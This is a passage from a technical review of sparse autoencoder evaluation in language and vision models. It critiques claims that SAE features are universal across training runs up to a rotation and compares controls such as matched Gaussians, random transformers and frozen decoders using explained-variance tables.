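The lack of an L0 figure matters even more, because an SAE trained with an L1 penalty can use as many latents as it needs. An input that is hard to represent sparsely may therefore activate more latents instead of lowering EV. This happened with the SAEs that Li trained on Gaussian samples, also with an L1 penalty. Li scored these SAEs on held-out Gaussian samples, so the comparison is test B. The statement in the earlier discussion of SigLIP that they were scored on real activations is incorrect.

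| Layer | Training and test data | FVU | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP layer 11 | Real activations | 0.096 | 223 |
| SigLIP layer 11 | Matched Gaussian | 0.106 | 819 |
| DINOv2 layer 11 | Real activations | 0.045 | 76 |
| DINOv2 layer 11 | Matched Gaussian | 0.074 | 376 |

On SigLIP, the SAE reached about the same EV on the Gaussian as on real activations, but it needed 3.7 times as many latents. It used 819 active latents on the Gaussian in a layer with 768 dimensions, enough for a perfect reconstruction in principle. On DINOv2, another image encoder, the SAE used almost five times as many latents on the Gaussian and still had a clearly higher error. Since the penalty was the same for real and Gaussian activations, these differences mean that the layers have structure beyond their mean and covariance that an SAE can exploit, although the EVs on SigLIP alone would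 have suggested almost none.

McCann's SAEs have the same kind of penalty, so the same could have happened there. For example, if the Gaussian samples activated 60 latents and the real activations 15, scores of 0.96 and 0.98 would not mean that the two were almost equally easy to represent. If the SAEs also used 60 latents on the real activations, a high EV would be unremarkable for any data with that mean and covariance, because the space has only 64 dimensions. McCann's result shows that EV alone can't separate the toy's activations from matched noise, but those activations could still have sparse structure.

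It also provides little evidence about language models, because there is no Gaussian score for Pythia. The toy model's activations have 64 dimensions and encode a handful of bracket types, positions and depths, so their covariance may be much more uneven than that of activations from a model trained on ordinary text. It would take little computation to run the seed-1 SAEs on a Gaussian matched to each Pythia site and count the active latents on both the Gaussian samples and the real activations.

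### Reconstruction without matching latents

McCann also tested whether an SAE's latents fire on the same tokens when the SAE is applied to a different training run. The test passed the same text through two Pythia runs, applied the seed-1 SAE to both, and correlated each latent's values between the runs across tokens. The average correlation was close to zero, between 0.009 and 0.075 depending on the site. On the toy, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.51.

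At one Pythia site, the SAE trained on seed 1 explained on average 75% of the variance of other runs' activations. If these correlations cover the same site, its latents must have fired on almost entirely different tokens in those runs than in seed 1. The latents would then have been detecting different things in the other runs, even though their sum still reconstructed the activations fairly well. The SAE therefore seems to work partly as a general copying map at that site, where EV can be high even if the latents' meanings don't carry over to other runs.

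McCann trained separate SAEs on each run and compared their decoder directions, matching every latent to its most similar counterpart in another run's SAE. The average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 at Pythia's intermediate layers and 0.89 at the toy model's late sites. McCann concludes that the decoders agree across runs while the encoders do not.

But if the runs' activations differ by a random rotation, as McCann argues, the directions learned from them should differ by the same rotation. An SAE trained on the rotated activations can do exactly as well as the original by rotating all its directions, and the rotated directions would match the originals only by chance. The best chance match has a cosine of about 0.16 with 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, and about 0.37 with 512 latents in 64 dimensions. A cosine of 0.9 is much too high for directions that rotated with the activations.

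The decoder directions may match because all the SAEs started from the same random weights and training barely moved those directions. McCann does not report the SAE seeds, but 65,536 activations are few enough to make this plausible for Pythia. The matches would then come from the shared initialization rather than from the models, and EV would be high because the encoders had learned to use a nearly random dictionary. Retraining the SAE for one of the runs from a different SAE seed would test this. If the average cosine fell to near the chance level while EV stayed the same, the agreement between decoders would not have come from shared features.

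## Rotating the activations before applying the autoencoder

If sibling runs have the same features in different coordinates, changing the coordinates before applying the SAE should raise the negative scores. McCann tested this with an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without changing lengths or angles. EV rose almost to its self-reconstruction level on the toy model and to between 0.85 and 0.99 on Pythia-70M, and McCann concluded that features are universal up to a random rotation. However, such a matrix also aligns the two runs' covariances, and the toy model's SAE had already scored 0.94 to 0.98 on Gaussian noise that shared only the mean and covariance of its own run's activations.

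### Fitting the rotation

The method, orthogonal Procrustes, needs activations from both runs on the same inputs. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses it to bring a model's activations for other languages closer to those for English, and credits the solution to Schönemann (1966). The steps below rotate run B's activations towards those of run A, the run that the SAE comes from.

1. Put each run's activations in a matrix, with one row per token, so that row i of both matrices belongs to the same token.
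2. Subtract the mean row from each matrix. Call the results B and A.
3. Compute M = BᵀA, which contains the covariance of every entry in run B with every entry in run A, multiplied by the number of tokens.
4. Factorise M as UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries.
5. Set R = UVᵀ and multiply the centred activations of run B by R.

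This R minimises the squared distance between the two sets, which is

‖BR − A‖² = ‖B‖² + ‖A‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM)

Only the last term depends on R. Substituting UΣVᵀ for M turns the trace into a sum of the entries of Σ, each multiplied by a diagonal entry of the orthogonal matrix VᵀRᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when VᵀRᵀU is the identity, which gives R = UVᵀ.

For example, suppose four tokens have centred activations (0, 3), (0, −3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in run B, and (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in run A. Then M has rows (0, −2) and (18, 0), its singular values are 18 and 2, and R has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying (0, 3) by R gives (3, 0), and the other three run B activations also match their run A counterparts exactly after rotation. If run B had 5 in place of 3, the first two tokens would rotate to (5, 0) and (−5, 0) instead of (3, 0) and (−3,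 0), because R cannot change a vector's length.

*Rotate2Think* (2026) also adds the target's mean after the rotation. An SAE needs this step too, because its biases suit activations centred on its own run's mean. McCann centres both matrices before the fit but does not describe how the mean is added back. The high scores suggest that the SAE received activations with run A's mean. If so, the procedure corrected the mean as well as the axes, and the recovery alone can't show how much each correction contributed.

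Overfitting is unlikely to explain the recovery. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, while the 65,536 Pythia activations per site contain over 33 million numbers.

### The scores after rotation

The table gives the results as EV and FVU. The distance of R from the identity I is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of R − I. For a random orthogonal matrix in d dimensions, this distance is about √(2d).

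| Comparison | EV after rotation | FVU after rotation | Distance of R from I | Distance if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy runs, shared weights | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.010 to 0.024 | 9.4 to 10.7 | 11.31 |
| Toy runs, no shared weights | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.013 to 0.035 | 10.80 to 11.25 | 11.31 |
| Pythia-70M runs | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 31.99 on average | 32.00 |
| Toy, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.98 to 0.999 | 0.001 to 0.02 | 2.9 to 10.4 | 11.31 |
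| Pythia-70M layer 3, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 16.81 | 32.00 |

On the toy runs with shared weights, the explained variance at every internal site was within 0.025 of the SAE's explained variance on its own run. On Pythia, explained variance recovered best in the middle layers and worst at the input to the first layer.

Rotation recovered less of the EV between the two Pythia checkpoints than between any pair of fully trained runs. It raised EV from −0.86 to 0.73, but the SAE's EV on its own checkpoint was 0.907, so the SAE still left almost three times as much variance unexplained on the rotated activations (27% against 9.3%). Training between the two checkpoints probably changed the variances along the axes as well as their orientation, and a rotation can't undo a change in variance.

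### Evidence that the rotation is random

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) describe the universality hypothesis as the claim that different models converge towards similar representations of concepts. McCann proposes a version in which two runs have learned the same feature if some rotation matches their activation spaces. McCann also claims that the rotation is Haar-distributed, meaning every orientation is equally likely.

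The evidence that R is random comes from three checks on Pythia. The first is that R's distance from the identity is almost √(2d). Since ‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R), this shows only that the trace is close to zero. The second check uses the eigenvalues of R, which lie on the unit circle. McCann pooled 28,672 of them from 56 rotations and found that their angles followed the distribution expected for random rotations. A matrix that shifts every coordinate along by one place would pass both checks without being random. The third check rules out such reorderings, because the nearest permutation matrix is at a distance of 29.6 from R, about what one would expect for a random matrix.

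R may well be random, but we can infer little about features from that. A network's initial weights have almost no preferred orientation, so two runs initialized separately should end up randomly oriented relative to each other whether or not they learn the same things. The fit would return a random-looking matrix even if run B's activations were unrelated to run A's.

The distance can also be large when the activations have hardly moved. At the toy's input site, R was 10.4 from the identity between two checkpoints of one run, yet the SAE scored at least 0.90 without any rotation. The activations at this site vary along at most 14 of 64 directions, and the paired data do not determine R in the other 50, so the fitted R can be arbitrary there. If R were the identity on those 14 directions and random on the rest, its distance would be √(2 × 50) = 10. Neither the distance nor R's eigenvalues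 reflect how much the activations vary in each direction, which EV depends on.

### How much of the recovery covariance could explain

The earlier two-axis example shows a recovery that does depend on features. Run A's activations lie at (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). Suppose run B has the same four points rotated by 45 degrees, at (±1, ±1). The two runs have the same mean and covariance, so neither statistic can explain a difference in EV. Run A's SAE with k = 1 has an EV of 0.5 on run B. Rotating run B's activations back raises the EV to 1, compared with 0.818 on the matched Gaussian, so the rotation removes error that remains on the Gaussian.

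The toy transformer's scores leave much less room for such an effect. Before rotation, the FVU was above 1 at every internal site, and afterwards it was between 0.010 and 0.024. On the Gaussian matched to the SAE's own run, it was between 0.02 and 0.06. If the rotated activations have roughly the same mean and covariance as those from that run, these two properties could account for all but 0.05 of the drop, which was at least 0.976. McCann does not make this comparison, which uses published ranges rather than scores for individual sites.

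Only the remaining gap could be evidence about features, and the ranges leave its relative size very uncertain. The error after rotation could be anywhere from a sixth of the Gaussian's error to 1.2 times it. The missing L0 adds to the uncertainty. The toy's recovery is therefore compatible with shared features but is weak evidence for them.

Pythia has no Gaussian score, so its recovery cannot be divided in this way. If one direction holds most of the variance at a site, aligning that direction alone could restore most of the EV. Delisle and Tan study such directions in a version of Pythia-70M, among other models.

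Two controls would separate the effect of covariance from the effect of features. The first is to draw samples from a Gaussian matched to run B's activations, rotate them by the R already fitted to the real activations, and apply run A's SAE. If the SAE scored the same on these samples as on the rotated activations, it would be gaining nothing from structure in the activations that the Gaussian lacks.

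The second control shuffles the rows of B before the fit, so each token is paired with an unrelated one. R then contains no information about which features correspond. It can still line up the covariances when variance is very uneven, because chance correlations alone make M's entries largest for pairs of high-variance directions, one from each run. If EV recovered just as well with shuffled rows, the original recovery would not depend on the two runs representing the same token in corresponding ways.

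### Latents recover less than EV

McCann also repeated the firing test after rotation. On the toy, the average correlation rose to between 0.27 and 0.74, depending on the site, compared with 0.96 to 1.00 for the SAE on its own run. On Pythia, it rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5.

These improvements are large, but EV recovers far more. A correlation of 0.44 means that a latent's values in one run explain about 19% of the variance of its values in the other. So at most Pythia sites, the SAE reconstructs the rotated activations well, but its latents usually fire on different tokens in the two runs. McCann attributes the shortfall to a smaller, non-orthogonal difference between the runs.

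*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a short proof that reconstruction can't detect such a change in a linear autoencoder. Let W be a decoder whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and let the latents be z = Wᵀh for an activation h. Replace W by WQ, where Q is any k × k orthogonal matrix. The reconstruction stays the same, because

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

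but the latents become Qᵀz. If Q turns two uncorrelated latents of equal variance by 45 degrees, each new latent has a correlation of 0.71 with the corresponding old one, and an input that activated one latent now activates both. A classifier that reads all the latents can undo the change. One that reads only a few of them may lose information.

An SAE with ReLU does not have this complete freedom, so the proof shows what EV can miss but not that EV missed it here. The correlations could also be low because of small errors in the fit, since a latent that fires rarely can switch on or off when the rotated activation differs slightly from run A's activation for the same token. One could test this by adding random errors of the same size as the fit's errors to run A's own activations and measuring how far the correlations fall. If they fell to between 0.25 and 0.44, the runs could share many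 more features than the firing test suggests.

### Decoder directions that match too well

The decoder directions of SAEs trained on different runs match far too closely for the runs to differ by a random rotation. The best match expected by chance among m directions in d dimensions has a cosine of about √(2 ln m / d), which is 0.18 on Pythia. McCann reports 0.91 to 0.93, and reaching even 0.9 by chance would take more than 10^180 directions.

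Given the fitted rotations, we should expect little agreement. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated image is tr(R)/d. Computed from McCann's eigenvalues, this is 0.0006 on Pythia, so a feature that followed the rotation would end up almost perpendicular to its original direction.

The toy runs with shared weights allow somewhat more agreement, because the shared output weights fix certain directions. A distance of 9.4 to 10.7 corresponds to an average cosine between 0.11 and 0.31, still far below the 0.89 McCann reports at the late sites.

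The matches also look too good compared with those between SAEs trained on a single model. EleutherAI compared two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The average cosine was 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder pairings agreed, and 0.33 for the rest. Two different models should not agree better than this in their raw coordinates. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a shared data order probably makes SAE seeds easier to match. This could improve matches between SAEs trained on one model, but it would not cancel a rotation between two models.

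The shared SAE seed suggested earlier could explain the high cosines, but only if training moved the directions very little. If two decoder directions start at the same random vector and training moves them in unrelated ways, their final cosine is roughly the product of their cosines with the start. A final cosine of 0.92 would mean that each stayed within about 16 degrees of the start. McCann also found that the share of latents with a match above 0.5 fell from at least 99% at intermediate layers to 62% at the last. If the shared seed explains the matches, training must have moved the directions further at the last layer.

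Comparing the trained decoders with their initial weights would show whether this happened. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for their own SAEs in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. A second test is to apply the fitted rotation to one run's decoder directions and match them again. The cosines should rise if the directions represent features that rotated with the activations, and fall to the chance level if the directions come from a shared initialization.

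Two latents whose directions genuinely match may still do different things. Li proposes reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many have a similar effect on the model's output.

### Transfer to fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model, so it may leave the coordinates close to where they were. The post *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tests SAEs from two base models on fine-tuned versions of those models, without fitting a rotation. The Mistral-7B version was fine-tuned on mathematics. The Gemma-2b version was fine-tuned twice, first to follow instructions and then on Python code.

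| Transfer | Rotation | EV on the other model | Average firing correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to mathematics version | No | 0.58 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-2b to Python version | No | −10.27 | 0.39 |
| Toy run to toy run | Yes | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Pythia-70M run to run | Yes | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

EV poorly predicts whether the latents still fire on the same tokens. The Mistral SAE's EV was 0.58, down from 0.68 on the base model, but its latents kept firing on the same tokens. Gemma's EV fell from 0.97 to −10.27, yet its firing correlation was within the range that McCann found on Pythia with an EV of at least 0.85. About 10% of the Gemma latents had correlations above 0.8.

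The comparison is somewhat uneven. For these averages, the post sampled latents that fired reasonably often on the base model, which may have raised the correlations. It also removed activations with outlying lengths, less than 1% of the total, before calculating EV.

Before applying the SAEs, the post measured the cosine between the base and fine-tuned activations for the same token. The average was 0.965 for Mistral but 0.669 for Gemma, an early sign of the failure on Gemma. Kissane and colleagues, whose work the post extends, had already found that the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions were unusually different. A Procrustes fit would show how much of the failure comes from changes in the mean and axes, and how much from changes that a rotation can't correct.

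### Linear maps between larger differences

Models of different sizes have activations with different numbers of dimensions, so no orthogonal matrix can map one space onto the other. Chen and colleagues instead trained two affine maps for each pair of models, one from the larger to the smaller and one back. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, one maps the activation down, applies the SAE, and maps the result back up. Because both maps are affine, they can be merged into the SAE's weights and biases to give an ordinary SAE for the large model.

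Without further training, these SAEs did much worse than on their original models. The FVU rose from 0.17 on Pythia-70M to 0.52 on Pythia-160M, from 0.11 to 0.39 between two sizes of GPT-2, and from 0.21 on Gemma 2 2B to 0.42 on Gemma 2 9B. Part of the loss is inevitable, since the directions from Pythia-70M span at most 512 of Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions. The transferred SAEs were still a useful starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, training from the transferred SAE reached an EV of about 0.9 with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

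Chen and colleagues also tested the maps without relying on EV. They ran the early layers of the smaller GPT-2, mapped the activations into the larger model's space, and ran the larger model's remaining layers on them. The loss was 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07. A linear classifier trained on Pythia-70M activations worked about as well on mapped Pythia-160M activations as one trained directly on Pythia-160M. These results are better evidence of shared structure than a recovered EV, because noise with the right covariance would not preserve what each token means.

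McCann argues that the best map between runs of the same architecture is orthogonal rather than merely affine. The Procrustes fit can't establish this because it returns an orthogonal matrix for any data, and McCann reports no affine fit for comparison.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) does compare the two, using separately trained language models for different languages. Across 72 directed pairs, a single rotation reduced the mean squared error between matching activations from 2.258 to 0.689. An affine map reduced it to 0.439, so the relation between these models is not a pure rotation. But the rotation was better than the affine map at retrieving the matching item, raising accuracy from 0.2% before alignment to 88.7%. That result depends on how the inputs are paired and supports a shared structure more strongly than EV does, though the study tests whole activations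 rather than SAE latents.

McCann has not tested the account on models with more than ten billion parameters. *Features of SAEs are universal* says the account would be false if, for a pair of such models, EV were no higher after rotation than before. This test is too easy to pass, because Procrustes also aligns the covariances, which could raise EV even if the models had no features in common. A stricter test would require the fitted rotation to give a higher EV than one fitted to shuffled partners at the same L0, and the latents to fire on the same tokens in both models.

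## Random networks and frozen dictionaries as controls

A matched Gaussian keeps only the mean and covariance of the activations. If an SAE scores higher on real activations than on the Gaussian, the extra structure may come from what the model learned or from the text, where the same words recur and enter the network as the same vectors. A random transformer helps separate these sources because it processes real text with untrained weights. A frozen dictionary instead removes learning from the SAE, which has to reconstruct the trained model's activations from random directions.

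### Autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The paper first appeared in January 2025 and came out in revised form at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The SAEs used TopK with k = 32 and 64 latents per dimension, and each trained on 100 million tokens of web text. For each model size, the study compared five networks:

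- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Fully randomised:** Gaussian numbers replace every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Randomised except embeddings:** the same, but the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions keep their trained values.
- **Step 0:** the weights that the model had before training.
- **Noise input:** the trained model, but a new Gaussian vector replaces each token's embedding every time the token occurs, so the input carries no information about the text.

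To score interpretability, a language model reads passages in which a latent fires and writes a description of it. The model is then shown passages with some tokens highlighted and judges from the description whether the latent fired on those tokens. Across 100 latents per SAE, the random networks scored close to the trained ones, while the noise-input network scored much lower. EV showed the same pattern. Heap and colleagues give these results as charts rather than numbers, and in the revised version they claim similarity in many settings rather than all. The pattern held on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with ten times as much training data, and on Pythia-160M with 16 to 128 latents per dimension.

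A high EV on a trained language model is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. High interpretability scores are not evidence of this either, and they can be similar even when EV differs. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and k = 4 had clearly lower EV than the standard ones but similar interpretability scores.

The noise-input network differs from a matched Gaussian because its noise has equal variance in every direction and passes through the trained layers before it reaches the SAE. Heap and colleagues suggest that its EV is low because Gaussian vectors have the least structure for a given variance. The bound of Fletcher and colleagues implies that, with 32 of 32,768 latents active, no dictionary can explain more than 73% of the variance of isotropic noise in the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M. For Pythia-6.9B, with 4,096 dimensions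 and 262,144 latents, the limit is 18%. These limits apply to the noise as it enters the network, and later layers may make it easier to compress. Even so, much of the shortfall in EV could arise because the noise lacks the covariance of real activations. A Gaussian matched to each layer's activations would be a stricter control.

### Does the sparsity come from the text or the network?

Random networks could score well because text is already a sparse combination of features and random weights preserve that sparsity. If an input is x = Dz + noise, where z is sparse and the columns of D are the feature directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives Wx = WDz + W · noise. The directions change from D to WD, but the same few are active, so an SAE can still find a sparse code.

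Token embeddings are an extreme case because every occurrence of a token has the same vector at the network's input, and a fairly small set of tokens makes up most text. An SAE could give each common token its own latent and reconstruct most inputs with one active latent each, even if the embeddings are random. The repeated vectors form clusters of the kind that k-means can fit, and a matched Gaussian has no such clusters.

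The latents in random networks fit this account. In one randomised copy of Pythia-6.9B, a latent fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. A latent that fires on a single token has zero entropy. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Some latents in the trained Pythia-6.9B fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Trained and random networks therefore differ in ways that average EV and interpretability scores largely fail to capture.

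The other possibility is that random networks create sparsity. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated 256-dimensional vectors from 512 known directions, with about five active at a time, and passed them through a two-layer network with random weights. SAEs could represent the original vectors much more sparsely than Gaussian noise at the same EV, but this advantage was small after the network, which suggests that the network's outputs are fairly sparse regardless of the input. GloVe word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

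The experiments partly support both explanations, and Heap and colleagues don't choose between them. Their Gaussian noise matches the mean and standard deviation of the data but not the full covariance. Since the 512 directions differ in frequency, the variance is probably uneven, and covariance alone may explain part of the initial gap.

### High EV without the true directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also built synthetic data from known directions. Each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions. The SAEs matched these numbers, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20.

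When all directions were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an EV of about 0.67 but recovered almost no directions. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 directions had a cosine above 0.8 with a decoder direction. TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where the frequencies ranged over more than four orders of magnitude, EV was about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

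In the realistic version, the unequal frequencies explain much of the result. A direction's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to its frequency, so the most frequent 8% of directions carry about 55% of the variance. The three weaker SAEs recovered almost none but the most frequent directions, which can account for most of their EV.

That explanation fails when all directions are equally frequent. But these data have a nearly isotropic covariance, and even on isotropic noise, the bound of Fletcher and colleagues allows an EV of up to 0.973 with 20 of 3,200 latents active in 100 dimensions. An EV of 0.67 therefore does not require the true directions.

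In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recovery depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the data. Their vectors have 768 dimensions and about 60 active directions. The table shows some of their results for equally frequent directions. For the last column, they kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search for the best latent values for each input.

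| SAE | True directions | Average cosine with true directions | EV | EV after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| ReLU | 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| ReLU | 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| TopK | 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| TopK | 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.646 | 0.699 |
| TopK | 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.400 | 0.423 |

Here EV does fall as recovery gets worse, probably because the number of active directions is only 8% of the number of dimensions, compared with 20% in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. With 60 of 3,072 latents active, the maximum EV on isotropic noise is 0.675. The covariance of these data is somewhat uneven, which raises the maximum for a matched Gaussian, but probably not to the TopK SAE's 0.812.

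EV alone is still a poor guide to how many directions an SAE has found. The ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents found nearly every direction and had an EV of 0.659, about the same as the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues that found almost none. The encoder limited the ReLU SAE's EV, since searching for better latent values with the same dictionary raised it to 0.885.

The best type of SAE also differed between the studies. TopK was the only type to succeed on Korznikov and colleagues' simplest data, but ReLU recovered more than TopK when Choi and colleagues used 6,144 or more directions. Choi and colleagues' own method, which searches for the latent values throughout training, recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings. Across settings and methods, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, so it may be a useful check when those directions are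 unknown.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three that could learn less:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random initial values, and only the encoder and biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so a random projection determines when each latent can fire. The thresholds and decoder learn.
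- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its initial value.

The random directions were either isotropic (uniform over all directions) or drawn from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance, which favours high-variance directions. All of these SAEs train on real activations, which keep any sparse structure that a matched Gaussian would remove.

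The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that detects a labelled concept from one latent, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French.

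| SAE | EV | FVU | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.148 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.430 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.888 | 0.609 | 0.400 |

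Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen baselines match trained SAEs, and the best baselines do match them on some downstream scores. Soft-frozen SAEs also had an average interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for trained ones. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, which would explain why random directions do well at probing.

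Frozen SAEs do not match trained SAEs on EV. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one, and the fully frozen decoders leave about three to four times as much. Across three layers of two models, trained SAEs had significantly higher EV than frozen variants in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of the comparisons and at causal editing in 20. Of these three measures, EV is therefore the most reliable for detecting whether an SAE learned its directions.

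### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training, but it can still learn a lot, because a minimum cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. For example, if a random unit vector r is orthogonal to a unit feature vector f, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. By chance, the best match to f among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1.

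Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within reach of any soft-frozen latent is below 10^−315. They infer that soft-frozen SAEs must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. But the calculation concerns exact alignment, and partial alignment may be enough for a high EV.

The paper's results with tighter limits support the same conclusion. EV fell from 0.785 to 0.734 when the minimum cosine was raised to 0.9, and to 0.691 when it was raised to 0.95. With a frozen decoder, EV was 0.430. Letting each direction turn by up to 18 degrees therefore closes about 60% of the gap between a frozen decoder and a trained one.

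An ordinary SAE may not move its directions much further at first. In one JumpReLU run, EV was 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.86 at the end. At the 5% point, most decoder directions were still close to their initial values. This makes it more plausible that the matching decoders in McCann's study came from a shared SAE seed.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) provides further evidence that soft-frozen latents learn. Noël trained six SAEs from the same initial weights, two of them soft-frozen, and measured how much switching off each latent changed the model's predictions. Researchers usually measure this at the token where the latent fires most strongly, but that token differs between SAEs. With this method on Gemma 2 2B, differences between the SAEs in the effects of particular latents made up 7.6% of the variance in the measurements. Measuring every SAE at the same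 tokens reduced this share to about zero. The soft-frozen latents therefore had about the same relative importance as their freely trained counterparts, though this result covers only the 93 latents that fired in all six SAEs at shared tokens.

### Earth embeddings as a counter-case

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much larger benefit from learning the dictionary. Its frozen baseline is a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 random decoder directions and a trained encoder. At an L0 of 16, this SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained on AlphaEarth, whose vectors have 64 dimensions, while trained SAEs left 2.7%. On Tessera, with 128 dimensions, the figures were 47% and 8.4%.

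The frozen baseline also helps explain the SAEs' lead over PCA. On AlphaEarth, 16 principal components explained 70% of the variance and the frozen SAE explained 78%, so choosing different directions for each pixel helps even when the directions are random. On Tessera, PCA explained 52% and the frozen SAE explained 54%, so almost all of the lead came from learning the directions.

However, training made little difference to measures of what the latents represent. The study compared each latent on AlphaEarth with 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. Among latents that separated any class better than chance, 88% in the trained SAE and 89% in the frozen one aligned with at most one group. These shares were high because the latents were sparse. To count as aligned with a group, a usually silent latent had to fire on at least 30% of the pixels in the group or 30% of those outside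 it, but the average latent fired on only 1.6% of all pixels. Most latents therefore aligned with no group, whether their directions were trained or random.

### Why the controls seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare SAEs with the same kind of frozen decoder. The table uses isotropic random directions throughout.

| Data | Dimensions | L0 | Trained FVU | Frozen-decoder FVU | Ratio |
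|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 64 | 16 | 0.027 | 0.22 | 8.1 |
| Tessera | 128 | 16 | 0.084 | 0.47 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 160 | 0.148 | 0.570 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 4,096 | 160 | 0.195 | 0.732 | 3.8 |

A frozen decoder does much worse than a trained one on all four. Korznikov and colleagues get their close match in EV from the soft-frozen decoder, which the Earth study doesn't use. Both studies find that frozen SAEs do far better on interpretability measures than on EV.

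Letting L0 vary can hide the difference again. Li trained SAEs with random decoders under a fixed sparsity penalty. On layer 11 of SigLIP, these SAEs left 14.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for ordinary SAEs, but they used 929 active latents per input instead of 223. Li also tested whether switching off a latent changes the image encoder's output in the same way as switching off its match in another SAE. Between ordinary SAEs, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pair passed when the second SAE had a random decoder, partly because random directions rarely lie close to learned ones.

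A trained dictionary can outperform a frozen one partly by learning the activations' covariance. On Gemma, drawing the frozen directions from a Gaussian with that covariance raised EV from 0.430 to 0.570, closing a third of the gap between the isotropic frozen decoder and the trained SAE. The Earth study reports only random unit-length directions, so covariance may also explain part of its large gap. With 16 of 1,024 latents active in 64 dimensions, even isotropic noise has an EV ceiling of 0.983, above the trained SAE's 0.973 on AlphaEarth. The gap between the frozen and trained dictionaries shows that fitting the directions to the data matters, but not that the data contain sparse features. Training an SAE on the matched Gaussian (test B) would address that question.

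The random-transformer result is compatible with this, because an SAE can learn directions that suit a random network's activations about as well as it can for a trained network. EV therefore depends strongly on whether the dictionary fits the data, but not on whether the structure in the data came from training the model.

The table lists what each control keeps. "Covariance" means the covariance of the trained model's activations, and "learned directions" means decoder directions that the SAE fitted to data.

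| Control | Token statistics | Covariance | Learned model weights | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched Gaussian, test A | No | Yes | Only their effect on mean and covariance | Yes, from real activations |
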